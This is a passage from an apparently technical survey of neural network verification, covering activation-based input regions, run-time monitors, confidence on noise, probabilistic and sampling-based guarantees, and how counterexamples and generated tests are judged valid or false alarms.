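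A single pattern can also miss most of the inputs that should share an answer. In one head-on encounter for ACAS Xu, balls around three examples cover 4% of the area where the advice is a weak left turn. A pattern mined from the whole area covers 26%, and dropping the constraints on unnecessary neurons raises this to 32%.

Patterns are harder to verify in larger networks. Geng and colleagues could estimate patterns for VGG-19, an image classifier with 8,192 neurons in the layers they examined, but could not verify them. The patterns rejected every adversarial image they generated, 100 per attack for each original image. However, the attacks were designed only to change the label, and an attack also designed to match the pattern might produce images that the patterns accept.

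### Bounds on a late layer and a run-time monitor

An engineer can avoid analyzing most of a large network by starting the proof near its output. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, did this for an Audi network that takes a camera image and computes the next point for the car to drive to. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network never outputs a point that would steer the car far to the left when the road bends right.

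They chose a layer close to the output, ran the training images through the network, and recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron in that layer. If one neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof assumed that it stayed between these limits. The resulting box was often too loose, so they sometimes also recorded the lowest and highest difference between neighbouring neurons. This condition turned the square into a strip in the two-sensor example.

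The condition "the road bends to the right" is as hard to define in terms of pixels as "runway visible", so Cheng and colleagues train a small classifier to recognise the bend from the activations in the chosen layer. The verifier then looks for activations within the recorded bounds that the classifier labels as a right bend and for which the remaining layers produce a forbidden output. If none exist, the property holds for every image whose activations stay within the bounds and that the classifier labels as a right bend.

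In operation, a monitor compares the layer's values with the bounds for each new image and raises a warning if any value falls outside them. The proof doesn't cover an image that triggers a warning, and the warning may also reveal a gap in the training data. If the classifier misses right bends in a share m of all images, the guarantee is only statistical and holds with probability 1 − m. Even this weaker guarantee assumes that the network behaves safely on the training images that the classifier misses.

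The images came from one stretch of a German motorway, in varying weather and from different lanes. Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left in a right bend, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight. They suspect the second proof failed because of a limitation of the network itself.

### Boxes in an embedding space

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) also start near the output, but they check whether a classifier has sensible reasons for its answers. One property they check is that an image labelled "truck" should show wheels more strongly than ears.

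They compare such concepts using CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. CLIP turns an image or a text into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers, and training makes the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. The direction for "wheels" is the average embedding of many captions that mention wheels, and an image's score for "wheels" is the cosine of the angle between its embedding and that direction. When two concepts are compared on the same image, the length of the image's embedding cancels out, so the condition is linear in the embedding. A solver can therefore check each property in seconds.

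Mangal and colleagues first used CLIP itself as the classifier. For each class, the region was the box of embeddings in which every coordinate lies within γ standard deviations of its mean, with γ equal to 0.25, 1 or 2. The solver found a counterexample in every case, and the strongest violation grew from about 0.3 in the smallest box to about 6 in the largest.

These boxes may also contain very few real images, because each added dimension excludes more of them, as with DFV's cube. If the 512 coordinates were independent and normally distributed, even the largest box would contain only about one embedding in 23 billion. Real coordinates are correlated, so the true share is higher, but it could still be small. Mangal and colleagues generated images from the centre of the box for "car" and got recognisable car features, which shows that the centre is sensible but not how many real images the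 box contains.

Their second classifier was a ResNet18, a common image network, with a test accuracy of 97% on ten classes. They learned a linear map from its embeddings to CLIP's, so that CLIP's concepts could serve for it too. Here each box ran from the lowest to the highest value of each coordinate over a chosen set of images, so it contained all the images in that set. They tried three sets:

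- all images that the network assigns to a class
- only those it assigns correctly
- groups within a class that share a pattern of neurons

Violations became weaker with each successive set. For trucks and cars, the shared patterns gave 21 boxes. Three of these had no violations of any property, but each contained only one embedding, so a proof over it amounted to an ordinary test. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and they often traced the violations to noise in the region.

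### What an inner region makes possible

The verifier analyzes only the layers after the chosen one, so the size of the earlier layers doesn't affect how hard these proofs are. This let Cheng and colleagues get results in 2019 for a driving network that was too large for the verifiers of the time to handle in full.

A late layer with few neurons also makes high coverage easier to reach. Suppose an engineer records the minimum and maximum activation of each of d neurons over n images not used in training. A new image from the same source has at most a 2/(n + 1) chance of falling outside a given neuron's range, and so at most a 2d/(n + 1) chance of falling outside the box. With 10,000 images, this bound is 0.1% for five neurons and about 10% for 512.

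The greatest advantage is that the system can check whether each input it receives lies in the region. The network computes the activations anyway, so the monitor only has to make a few comparisons. If the monitor raises no alarm, the proved property holds for the current input, whatever distribution it came from. A ball around a training example allows the same check, but almost no new image would fall inside the ball.

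The monitor is only practical if warnings are rare. The MNIST patterns with δ = 0.99 would give a warning for 22% of genuine test images. For a property of a single output, the system could also check the output directly, without a proof. But the proof shows in advance that this check can't fail within the bounds, so designers know they need a fallback only for inputs outside them.

### Noise with familiar activations

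The main objection to these regions is that an input can produce activations like those of real inputs without resembling any of them. Network A's single neuron, which computes ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.5), is off for every real pair of readings. The region where it is off excludes the spurious violation at (1, 0) but includes (0, 1), where the readings differ by just as much. This region fills 87.5% of the square, and the real strip makes up only about a ninth of that area.

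Image networks also map different inputs to the same embedding. A typical ResNet18 turns about 150,000 pixel values into 512 numbers, so any photograph can be changed slightly in roughly 150,000 independent directions without changing its embedding. A lemma in Mangal and colleagues' appendix confirms that all images with the same embedding get the same verdict. The method doesn't rule out that some of these images look like static, though counting dimensions doesn't prove that any do.

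Cheng and colleagues write that bounds from training data can avoid "unstructured input such as noise". The bounds exclude noise that drives some neuron outside its bounds, but other noise can satisfy the proof's assumptions and go undetected by the monitor. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their larger balls contain "garbage" images. They treat a counterexample that is a good image as a fault in the network, and one that is garbage as a reason to refine the pattern.

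A more serious problem is that the region depends on the network being verified. Suppose an engineer mines a pattern for Network B, which computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.7), from readings between 0.4 and 0.6. The neuron is off for all of them, so the region is x1 + x2 ≤ 1.7. If real pairs are spread evenly over the strip, this region contains 86% of them, compared with 18% for the box around the examples. The property holds throughout the region because the output is always 0 there. But the region excludes every pair on which the network fails, because the neuron that causes the failures also determines the region's boundary.

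The search for minimal patterns is biased toward regions where the proof succeeds, because it fixes a neuron again whenever freeing it would make the proof fail. The result therefore describes where the network is safe, but is not an independent test of the network. Retraining the network also changes the region, so two networks that pass nominally the same specification may have passed it on different inputs.

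A monitor catches the fault in Network B because the neuron switches on at (1, 1), but it can't catch a fault where the network ignores something in the input. Cheng and colleagues tried to train a classifier to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes from the late layers of the Audi network, and it did little better than chance. They explain that late layers discard information the output doesn't need. If a network wrongly ignores a vehicle, its late activations will be much the same as for an empty lane, and the monitor won't raise a warning.

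### Keeping only confident inputs

Several studies of global robustness restrict the region by the network's confidence, which depends only on the scores in its last layer. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) explains that no useful classifier can keep its label under small changes to every input, because some inputs lie right beside the boundary between two labels. The paper therefore considers only inputs on which the confidence reaches a threshold, and looks for the lowest threshold at which the classifier is robust.

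This requirement has two versions. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) requires every input within ε of an input the network classifies confidently to get the same label as that input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) compares only pairs in which the network is confident about both inputs.

The 2026 study illustrates the difference with a network that has one input x and is at least 75% confident when x is above about 1.1 (class 0) or below about −1.1 (class 1). When ε is 1.5, the 2024 requirement fails because the network confidently assigns 1.1 to class 0 but assigns −0.4, which is 1.5 away, to class 1 with less than 75% confidence. The 2026 requirement holds because confident inputs from different classes are at least 2.2 apart, which is more than ε.

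A confidence threshold needs no training data, and a system can check it for each input. But the threshold may exclude every input. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) searched for the lowest threshold at which networks trained on census records are robust. For the larger perturbations, no valid input could reach that threshold, so the property held only because the region was empty.

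A region defined by a confidence threshold depends even more on the network than one based on inner neurons does. Dividing all the network's final scores by ten changes no label but lowers its confidence, so it could pass at a given threshold only because its confidence never gets that high. The threshold also excludes static only if the network's confidence on static is low. In VeriFlow's experiments, Marabou found static that a digit classifier labelled with high confidence.

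## Keeping noise in the region, or replacing the region with probabilities

The regions described so far are all meant to exclude noise. Some researchers instead keep noise in the region and require the network to respond to it sensibly. Others assign probabilities to the inputs and limit how often the property may fail.

The first group starts from the fact that networks do receive strange inputs. The two-sensor strip excluded (1, 0), but the network receives that pair if a cable comes loose and the second sensor reads 0. Attackers can submit any input, and cameras encounter glare, fog and dead pixels that the training data didn't include.

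Static has no right label, so the property has to change. The usual choice is low confidence. A classifier with K labels turns its scores into confidences with the softmax function:

> confidence in label k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))

The property requires the largest of these to stay below a limit, so that the system can pass doubtful inputs to a person or a backup sensor. VeriFlow's tail check required low confidence on unusual digits, whereas this property requires it on everything that isn't a digit. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) calls this a minimal requirement for any classifier and proves that ordinary ReLU networks fail it.

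### Why ReLU networks are confident far from the data

Once we know which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is a linear function plus a constant. Each on-off combination applies in one convex region of the input space, and there are finitely many such regions. Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The path is a straight line, so it can't leave a convex region and come back. It therefore changes region only finitely often and ends up in one that extends to infinity. There the score for label k is

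> f_k(αx) = α·(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are the weights and the constant for that region. The gap between the top score and any other grows in proportion to α, so the confidence in the top label tends to 1. The theorem covers almost every direction x, provided that no two labels have identical weights in the region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

For example, suppose a classifier labels pairs of sensor readings "high" with score x1 + x2 and "low" with score 2 − x1 − x2. At (0.6, 0.6), the gap between the scores is 0.4 and the confidence in "high" is 60%. At (6, 6), which sensors scaled from 0 to 1 can't produce, the gap is 22 and the confidence is within a billionth of 1. Dividing all the scores by a constant greater than 1 lowers the confidence at (6, 6), but inputs further out still get confidence that close to 1.

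The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values can't grow without limit. But *Deep neural networks are easily fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) had already shown that networks can be highly confident on meaningless "fooling images", and Hein and colleagues measured confidence on noise. They made noise images by shuffling the pixels of real ones or drawing pixels at random, then smoothing the result. For "adversarial noise", they used PGD to raise the confidence by changing each pixel by up to 0.3. The table gives the average top confidence of CIFAR-10 classifiers trained in three ways.

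| Input | Ordinary training | Also trained on noise | Also trained on adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarial noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |

With ten labels, 0.100 is the lowest possible confidence in the top label. Training on adversarial noise worked well here and did not raise the test error, which was between 8.4% and 8.9% for all three networks. It worked less well on SVHN, a data set of house numbers. Hein and colleagues scaled up random images until the network was 99.9% confident, then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. The network trained on adversarial noise was still more than 95% confident on half of these images.

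### Proofs of low confidence

Because attacks can miss noise that a network classifies confidently, several groups have tried to prove that there is none. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) take an image that belongs to no class and use interval bounds to compute an upper bound on the network's confidence throughout a ball around it. If label k outscores each other label l by at most u_l throughout the ball, the confidence in k can't exceed 1/(1 + the sum of e^(−u_l)). They train the network to lower this bound. The guarantees extended to kinds of out-of-distribution images absent from training, and accuracy fell only a little. Training for provable robustness around in-distribution images usually reduces accuracy much more.

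*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) combines an ordinary classifier with a second, certified network that only distinguishes in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. The combined model also avoids overconfidence far from the training data. However, *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that certified detectors can't compete with adversarially trained ones in a common test where each pixel may change by up to 8/255.

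Those methods train the network to be easy to verify. In *Make Sure You're Unsure*, Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021) verify networks trained without that aim, including networks whose weights or active neurons vary randomly from run to run. They measure detection by the AUC, the probability that a random foreign image gets lower confidence than a random real one, which is 50% for guessing. The worst-case AUC lies between the guaranteed AUC, which uses a proven upper limit on confidence in the ball around each foreign image, and the AUC under attack, which uses the highest confidence that an attack found there.

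For a small digit classifier shown handwritten letters, with ε = 0.01, the guaranteed AUC was 65% and the AUC under attack was 87%. For the largest CIFAR-10 network, shown images from CIFAR-100, the guaranteed AUC was 29.5% and the AUC under attack was 67.4%, even with a smaller ε of 0.001. The earlier bounding method guaranteed 0% for this network, so 29.5% is an improvement, but it is still below the 50% that random guessing would give.

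Berrada and colleagues also replaced the worst image in a ball with random noise. They assumed only that the noise in each pixel is independent, averages zero, stays within 0.04 and meets a limit on its tails. For another digit classifier, this raised the guaranteed AUC from about 5% to 23%, probably because independent pixel changes partly cancel out, while those in a worst-case image can all shift the output in the same direction.

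Each of these balls surrounds a particular foreign image, so together they leave out almost all static, just as balls around training images leave out almost all real images.

### Bounding everything a detector accepts

We can bound the set of inputs that the detector accepts, instead of testing noise images one by one. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) does this for a classifier with two ordinary labels and a third output for "neither". The detector accepts an input when the higher of the two ordinary scores exceeds the third. The paper's method, INVPROP, picks a direction c and calculates a number m such that c · x ≥ m for every accepted input x, so the detector rejects any input with c · x < m. Using 40 directions gives a polygon that contains every accepted input, including any accepted noise.

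In their example, the inputs are points in a square and the real data form two separate clusters. The first polygon was 4.39 times as large as the area the detector accepts. Splitting the square into quarters and bounding each one separately reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) adds an inner region where the detector provably accepts every point. This region covered about 90% of the accepted area and took 7 seconds to compute.

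For inputs with many more coordinates, such as images, Kotha and colleagues expect their method to work best with plain boxes, and warn that splitting the input space may not scale.

A detector can let the engineer keep all noise in the region by proving that

> for every x in the input space, the detector rejects x or f(x) satisfies P

In the two-sensor example, suppose the detector rejects any pair with |x1 − x2| > 0.05. Network A then passes verification on the whole square. The verifier does the same work as for the strip, because the boundary has moved from the specification into the system. But as with a run-time monitor, a loose cable now leads to a rejection instead of a wrong output.

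A detector that rejects every input would also pass, so the engineer needs to measure how many real inputs it rejects. For attacks on real images, the detector in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) provably rejects every adversarial example within a set Euclidean distance, but it also rejects some clean images.

### Choosing networks that agree in new conditions

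Rejecting an input is a poor choice when it is unfamiliar but meaningful. For example, a controller must still act when traffic is heavier than in its training data. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) use a verifier to choose networks that are likely to handle such inputs well. They train many networks on the same data with different random seeds, and assume that successful networks give similar answers while unsuccessful ones go wrong in different ways.

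The engineer first writes down a region R for the new conditions. For each pair of networks, the verifier then finds

> the maximum over x in R of |N1(x) − N2(x)|

by feeding the same input to both networks and asking whether their outputs can differ by at least α, with a binary search over α. Network A and a network that always outputs 0 agree everywhere on the strip, for instance, but differ by 0.5 at (1, 0). Each network's score is its average disagreement with the others. Amir and colleagues remove the quarter with the highest scores, recalculate, and repeat. For two of the tasks below, they used a variant that compares outputs only when both meet a given condition.

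| Task | Change from training | Networks | Failed in the new conditions | Kept | Failures among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Platform about four times as long | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Drive a car out of a valley | Longer track, harder start | 16 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Control internet traffic | Initial rate up to 8 times the link's capacity, not 1.5 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
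| Add two of ten numbers | Numbers up to 1,000, not 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

When Amir and colleagues estimated the disagreements from 1,000 random inputs instead of using the verifier, the procedure sometimes kept a network that failed. The addition test was easier than it looks, because its ten networks were the five best and the five worst of 50.

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. If both sensors always gave the same reading in training, every network might learn to use only the first one. They would then all give the same wrong answer when that sensor broke.

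### Replacing "for every input" with a probability

The second group changes the statement to prove. It requires that

> for x drawn from a distribution D, f(x) satisfies P with probability at least 1 − δ

A noise input can then break the property without spoiling the result, as long as such inputs are rare enough under D.

Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, arrived at this idea from models whose latent variables are normally distributed. Such a model may produce garbage from extreme but very unlikely values. A proof that covered the worst latent value would therefore tend to give "meaningless or trivial results". They keep the worst case for the ordinary input x and use a probability only for the latent vector z:

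> for every x in R, the probability over z that f(x, z) breaks P is at most δ

Sampling z could only estimate this probability, so they calculate an upper limit. They choose a box of latent vectors and, within it, find a linear function g + ν · z that is at least as large as the violation for every x in R. Because z is normal, ν · z is normal too, and a standard formula gives the probability that the linear function reaches zero. The limit is

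> P(violation) ≤ P(g + ν · z ≥ 0) + P(z lies outside the box)

A larger box reduces the second term but makes the linear function looser, so an optimiser adjusts both together.

With the sensor generator from DFV, Network B's output is ReLU(0.3·z1 − 0.7), which exceeds 0.1 when z1 is above about 2.67. If the box stops at z1 = 2.66, the output inside it never exceeds 0.098, so a constant function is enough to make the first term zero. The second term is 0.39%, so the property holds with a probability of at least 99.6%. DFV passed this network with c = 2 and failed it with c = 3. Here it passes with a tolerance of 1% and fails with 0.1%. Someone still has to choose the tolerance, but a failure rate is easier to discuss than a bound on latent coordinates.

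Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on a small model trained on cumulative distribution functions to complete a curve from a few known points. They proved upper and lower limits on the model's output over short intervals of the input, and each limit holds with 99% probability. The limits generally rose from left to right, as they should, because cumulative distribution functions never decrease.

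### Estimating rare violations

For larger networks, an engineer can give up the proof and estimate the probability. The simplest way is to draw inputs from D and count violations, but if one input in a billion breaks the property, a million draws will almost certainly find nothing. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score s(x) that is negative when the property holds and rises to zero at a violation:

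1. Draw N inputs from D and calculate their scores.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the new level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N inputs again. Move each copy by many small random steps that preserve the distribution D, refusing any step that takes its score below the level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares of inputs that reached each level.

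Suppose we raise the limit on Network A's output to 0.49 and draw pairs evenly from the unit square. Only the tiny corner where x1 − x2 exceeds 0.99 breaks the property. A run without sampling error would go as follows:

| Stage | Output needed to survive | Share that reaches it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.053 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.359 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.455 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.486 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
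| 5 | 0.490 | 0.5 | 0.00005 |

The estimate is 0.00005, or one pair in 20,000, which equals the area of the corner. Splitting isn't worth the extra computation for an event this common, because with Webb and colleagues' settings of 10,000 inputs and 1,000 steps per level, each new level takes about ten million runs of the network. But for a probability of one in a trillion, splitting needs roughly a hundred million runs, while simple counting would need a trillion draws to expect a single violation.

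Webb and colleagues compared their estimates with known answers for 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Splitting found a violation for all 172 properties that have one and estimated a probability of zero for the other 328. Simple counting with ten billion random draws missed eight of the 172. A typical run of splitting took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for counting. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters.

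A violation found this way is a real counterexample, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that there are no violations, because the procedure stops and reports zero when its running estimate falls below a chosen limit. The procedure also needs a score that varies between pairs. Network A always outputs 0 on the strip, so no pair is closer to a violation than any other, and the published procedure would never stop.

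In one MNIST experiment, Webb and colleagues set the limit at e^(−250), which is less than 10^(−108). MNIST images have 784 dimensions, so if D is uniform over a ball of radius ε around an image, the ball of half that radius has a probability of only 2^(−784), or about 10^(−236). A network could mislabel every image in the smaller ball, where the images are most like the original, and a correct estimate of the failure probability would still be below the limit. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits failures that arise by chance better than those an attacker looks for.

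The answer also depends on D. With the original limit of 0.1, Network B fails on 2% of pairs drawn evenly from the square, about 9% of those drawn evenly from the strip, and 0.4% of those drawn from the generator, which was trained mostly on mid-range readings. Berrada and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model of the uncertainty can make a system look more reliable than it is, which could have catastrophic results.

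Sometimes a simulator supplies the distribution. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) estimates the probability that a car breaks a traffic rule. It copies the simulated drives that have come closest to a violation and reruns each from the moment it reached the current threshold of closeness. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is.

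Real examples can also be used in place of a written distribution. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) replaces a computationally demanding robustness proof with a test that needs little computation and is tuned on unlabelled data. The method limits the probability that the test approves an altered input whose label differs from that of the clean original. The limit holds for any alteration within the ball, but only on average over clean inputs, so the test may be wrong more often for some kinds of input than for others. The tuning data must also come from the same source as the clean inputs the network will receive.

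### Distributions of prompts

Sampling only requires running the model, so an engineer can also use it on a language model far too large for an exact verifier. The distribution might consist of a harmful request chosen at random from a list, reworded at random and placed after a random opening. A person or a program then judges whether each response is acceptable. If n independent prompts produce no failures, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most

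> 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n

For 10,000 prompts, this limit is 0.03%, but it would be about 0.08% if three of them failed. Every sampled input is actual text, so this approach avoids the embedding gap that affected proofs about sentence classifiers.

The certificate covers only this way of generating prompts and depends on the judge being right. A limit of 0.03% also permits 300 failures in every million prompts. That may be acceptable if failures happen by accident, but a user who wants to cause one can keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.03% chance of causing a failure, 10,000 attempts drawn from the same distribution have a 95% chance of causing at least one, and an attacker who learns from each response may need far fewer.

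## Whether violations on noise are false alarms

When a verifier returns a counterexample outside the distribution, the network does produce the forbidden output on that input, but the failure may not need fixing. A failure that an attacker can trigger at will deserves more attention than one that no input in use would ever cause.

Toledo and colleagues regard the network's behaviour on noise as undefined, which would make every violation there a false alarm. A comparison with ordinary software suggests the opposite. A square-root function should report an error when it receives −4, and we would call it faulty if it returned 7. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that an animal classifier has no such error and will name an animal even when given a photograph of a car. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware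 Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, explain that a conventional program checks its input first and has separate code for errors. A network, however, runs much the same computation on every input. On this view, a violation on noise shows that the system lacks an input check.

### What makes a counterexample genuine

Riccio and Tonella count an input as valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently label it. The input then has a right answer, which the network can get wrong. It doesn't have to look realistic, since a digitally altered dog may look very odd and still be recognisable as a dog. But an engineer might care more about whether the input can occur in use, or whether someone can cause it to occur. For a classifier of traffic signs, these criteria can disagree about the same image:

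| Image | Can a person label it? | Can it occur by accident? | Can an attacker cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign with tiny pixel changes chosen to fool the classifier | Yes | Almost never | Yes, with access to the digital image |
| Stop sign partly covered by snow | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Frame turned white by glare | No | Yes | Yes, with a bright lamp |
| One particular image of random pixels | No | Almost never | Yes, with access to the digital image |

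Whether a label is necessary depends on the property. Network A outputs 0.5 at (1, 0), where the limit is 0.1. If a loose cable can produce this input and the output drives a motor that 0.5 would damage, the violation is genuine regardless of the true value of the quantity that the sensors measure. But if the output is an estimate of that quantity, there may be no right answer to compare it with.

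### False alarms close to real images

Verifiers also return false alarms inside small balls around real images. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, define them with an oracle O, which stands for a domain expert and returns every label that an image could reasonably have. If N(x′) is the network's label for a counterexample x′, then x′ is

> a false positive if N(x′) is in O(x′), and a true positive if it is not

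In one example, α,β-CROWN slightly alters a handwritten 0 that already looks a little like a 6, and the network classifies the result as a 6. The written property allows only 0, but an expert would accept either answer, so this is a false positive. In another example, the altered image still looks like a 1, but the network classifies it as a 3, which is a true positive.

No expert could examine thousands of counterexamples, so Afzal and colleagues replaced the oracle with a vote among other classifiers, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label counted if about 30% of them chose it. They ran α,β-CROWN on balls around 1,000 random images from each data set, using three networks for each, and then checked the vote by hand for one network per data set at a radius of 0.03:

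| | MNIST network | CIFAR-10 network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the vote | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| False positives after the manual check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper gives the manual rate for MNIST as 12.86%, but its own counts give 11.4%, which agrees with its true positive rate of 88.63%. It presents the vote's rates of 6.9% and 1.95% as results for the whole benchmarks, but they are for these two networks only. Over all the networks and radii, the vote's rates are 5.7% for MNIST and 3.4% for CIFAR-10.

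The vote is also a poor substitute for a person's judgment. On MNIST, it missed 44 of the 79 false positives, and 13 of the 48 counterexamples it dismissed were real faults.

Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the property to allow any label that the vote had given the original image. For the same MNIST network, false positives fell from 79 to 22, but the number of balls with a proof rose only from 294 to 307. In most balls that had produced a false alarm, the verifier probably found a genuine violation instead. Relaxing the property therefore produced more useful counterexamples but rarely changed the verdict.

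These false positives are ambiguous digits rather than noise, which the definition handles poorly. If an expert gives static no label, O(x′) is empty, so any answer from the network counts as a true positive. Afzal and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the oracle always returns at least one label. Their voting procedure also always returns one, because it lowers the threshold when the classifiers disagree and finally takes the most confident answer. Whether a violation on static counts as a false positive would therefore depend on the labels the other networks output.

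*From Counterexamples to Confidence* (Afzal, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, also mentions true and false negatives, the corresponding categories for balls with a proof. A false negative would presumably be a ball in which the network keeps its label although the right label changes. The thesis gives no counts of either kind, because it is generally infeasible to tell in advance whether a network is robust around an input.

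Afzal also proposes ignoring counterexamples on which the network has low confidence and leaving those inputs to a person. In one case, a network classified a picture as a horse with 86% confidence, and a small change to the picture switched the label to "deer" with 24% confidence. No counterexample in that ball reached 80% confidence, so the relaxed property held. This rule suits ambiguous images, but it wouldn't dismiss all noise, because ordinary classifiers are often confident on it.

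### When a false alarm becomes training data

A false alarm can do more damage if engineers use it to retrain the network. Liu (2023), in *Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Control Systems*, describes a network that helps a robot work beside a person by predicting the person's intention, such as "reaching" or "assembling", from their movements. If a small change to a recorded movement leaves the intention the same but changes the network's answer, the network is wrong, and Liu calls the changed movement a true adversary. A false adversary is a changed movement that really does express a different intention, so the network's new answer is right.

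Ordinary adversarial training gives both kinds the original label. In IADA, a method Liu developed with a colleague, a verifier finds the altered movements and a person checks their labels before they are used to train the network. The table gives the accuracy on validation data. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Training | Best accuracy | Accuracy after 5,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|
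| Recorded movements only | 85.9% | 81.6% |
| Adversarial training without a person's check | 84.1% | 58.5% |
| IADA | 92.0% | 92.0% |

The gap of 33.5 percentage points after 5,000 epochs exaggerates the benefit, because an engineer would have stopped the other two methods earlier. The gain over the best result of ordinary training is about six points. The person's check may not explain all of that gain, because IADA also expands its search for adversaries step by step. But the wrong labels are a plausible reason for the fall to 58.5%. On MNIST, where changing a few pixels rarely changes the digit, adversarial training improved the network without a person's check.

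### Counting invalid tests

Software testers have studied the problem on a larger scale. Their test generators alter inputs until a network fails, much as falsifiers do, and the testers usually assume that an altered input keeps its label. Dola and colleagues ran three generators on eight networks that classify handwritten digits or house numbers. They trained a VAE on the real images and rejected any test to which it assigned too low a probability. They chose the threshold that best separated the real images from pictures of clothes or of animals and vehicles.

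On average, the VAE rejected 42% of the tests. It rejected every test from one generator, DeepConcolic. These rates depend heavily on which model is used to filter the tests. For DLFuzz, a generator that adds faint noise to real images, the VAE rejected between 36% and 46% of the handwritten digits for three networks and less than 1% for a fourth. PixelCNN++, a density model trained on the same data, rejected all of them.

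Riccio and Tonella instead asked people to judge whether generated images were valid. They ran five generators on networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and objects (ImageNet), starting from images of a 5 for the digit networks and a pizza for the object network. Each generator produced 100 failures for each digit network and 20 for the object network. They paid 220 assessors, two of whom looked at each image and either chose a label or said that it showed nothing of the right kind. Two VAE-based programs, DAIV and SelfOracle, also classified the images as valid or invalid. The human figures below exclude images on which the two assessors disagreed about validity.

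| Images and generator | Accepted by DAIV | Accepted by SelfOracle | Recognised by people | Recognised images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST, DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST, Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST, Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
| SVHN, Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN, DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
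| ImageNet, Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |
| ImageNet, Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The people recognised every DLFuzz digit on which they agreed, although PixelCNN++ had rejected all of the DLFuzz digits in the earlier study. An image can be legible even when a learned model assigns it a very low likelihood. The two studies used different batches of images, but the difference between their results is large.

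The programs did worst on DeepXplore's digits, which often have a grey background instead of a black one. Both programs rejected most of the digits that people could read and accepted all 18 that people could not. On ImageNet, they accepted every image from Sinvad, including some that looked to people like an incoherent patchwork, because the VAEs had learned enough small details of photographs to reconstruct almost anything. Over the whole study, the programs agreed with people 78% of the time, which is good enough to help sort a large batch of counterexamples but not to dismiss a particular one.

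A violation can be a false alarm even when people recognise the image. People recognised 90% of Sinvad's house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5. One had become a 1, for example. If the digit has changed, the network may have been right to change its answer, which would make the alarm false.

### Faults that remain without noise

Restricting the region to meaningful inputs does not always remove all the violations. Network B, for example, fails at (1, 1), where both sensors agree. For images, the meaningful inputs lie in a thin part of pixel space called the data manifold. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image in this part that makes the network fail. In practice, researchers approximate the manifold with a generative model, so the term usually means such an image that the model can produce.

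Sinvad and Feature Perturbations search for failures by changing the internal values of a generative model, so they test this directly. On MNIST, people recognised nearly all of the images the two methods produced, and more than half of the recognised images still showed a 5 that the network had misclassified. On ImageNet, all 20 images from Feature Perturbations recognisably showed pizza, but the classifier had labelled them as something else.

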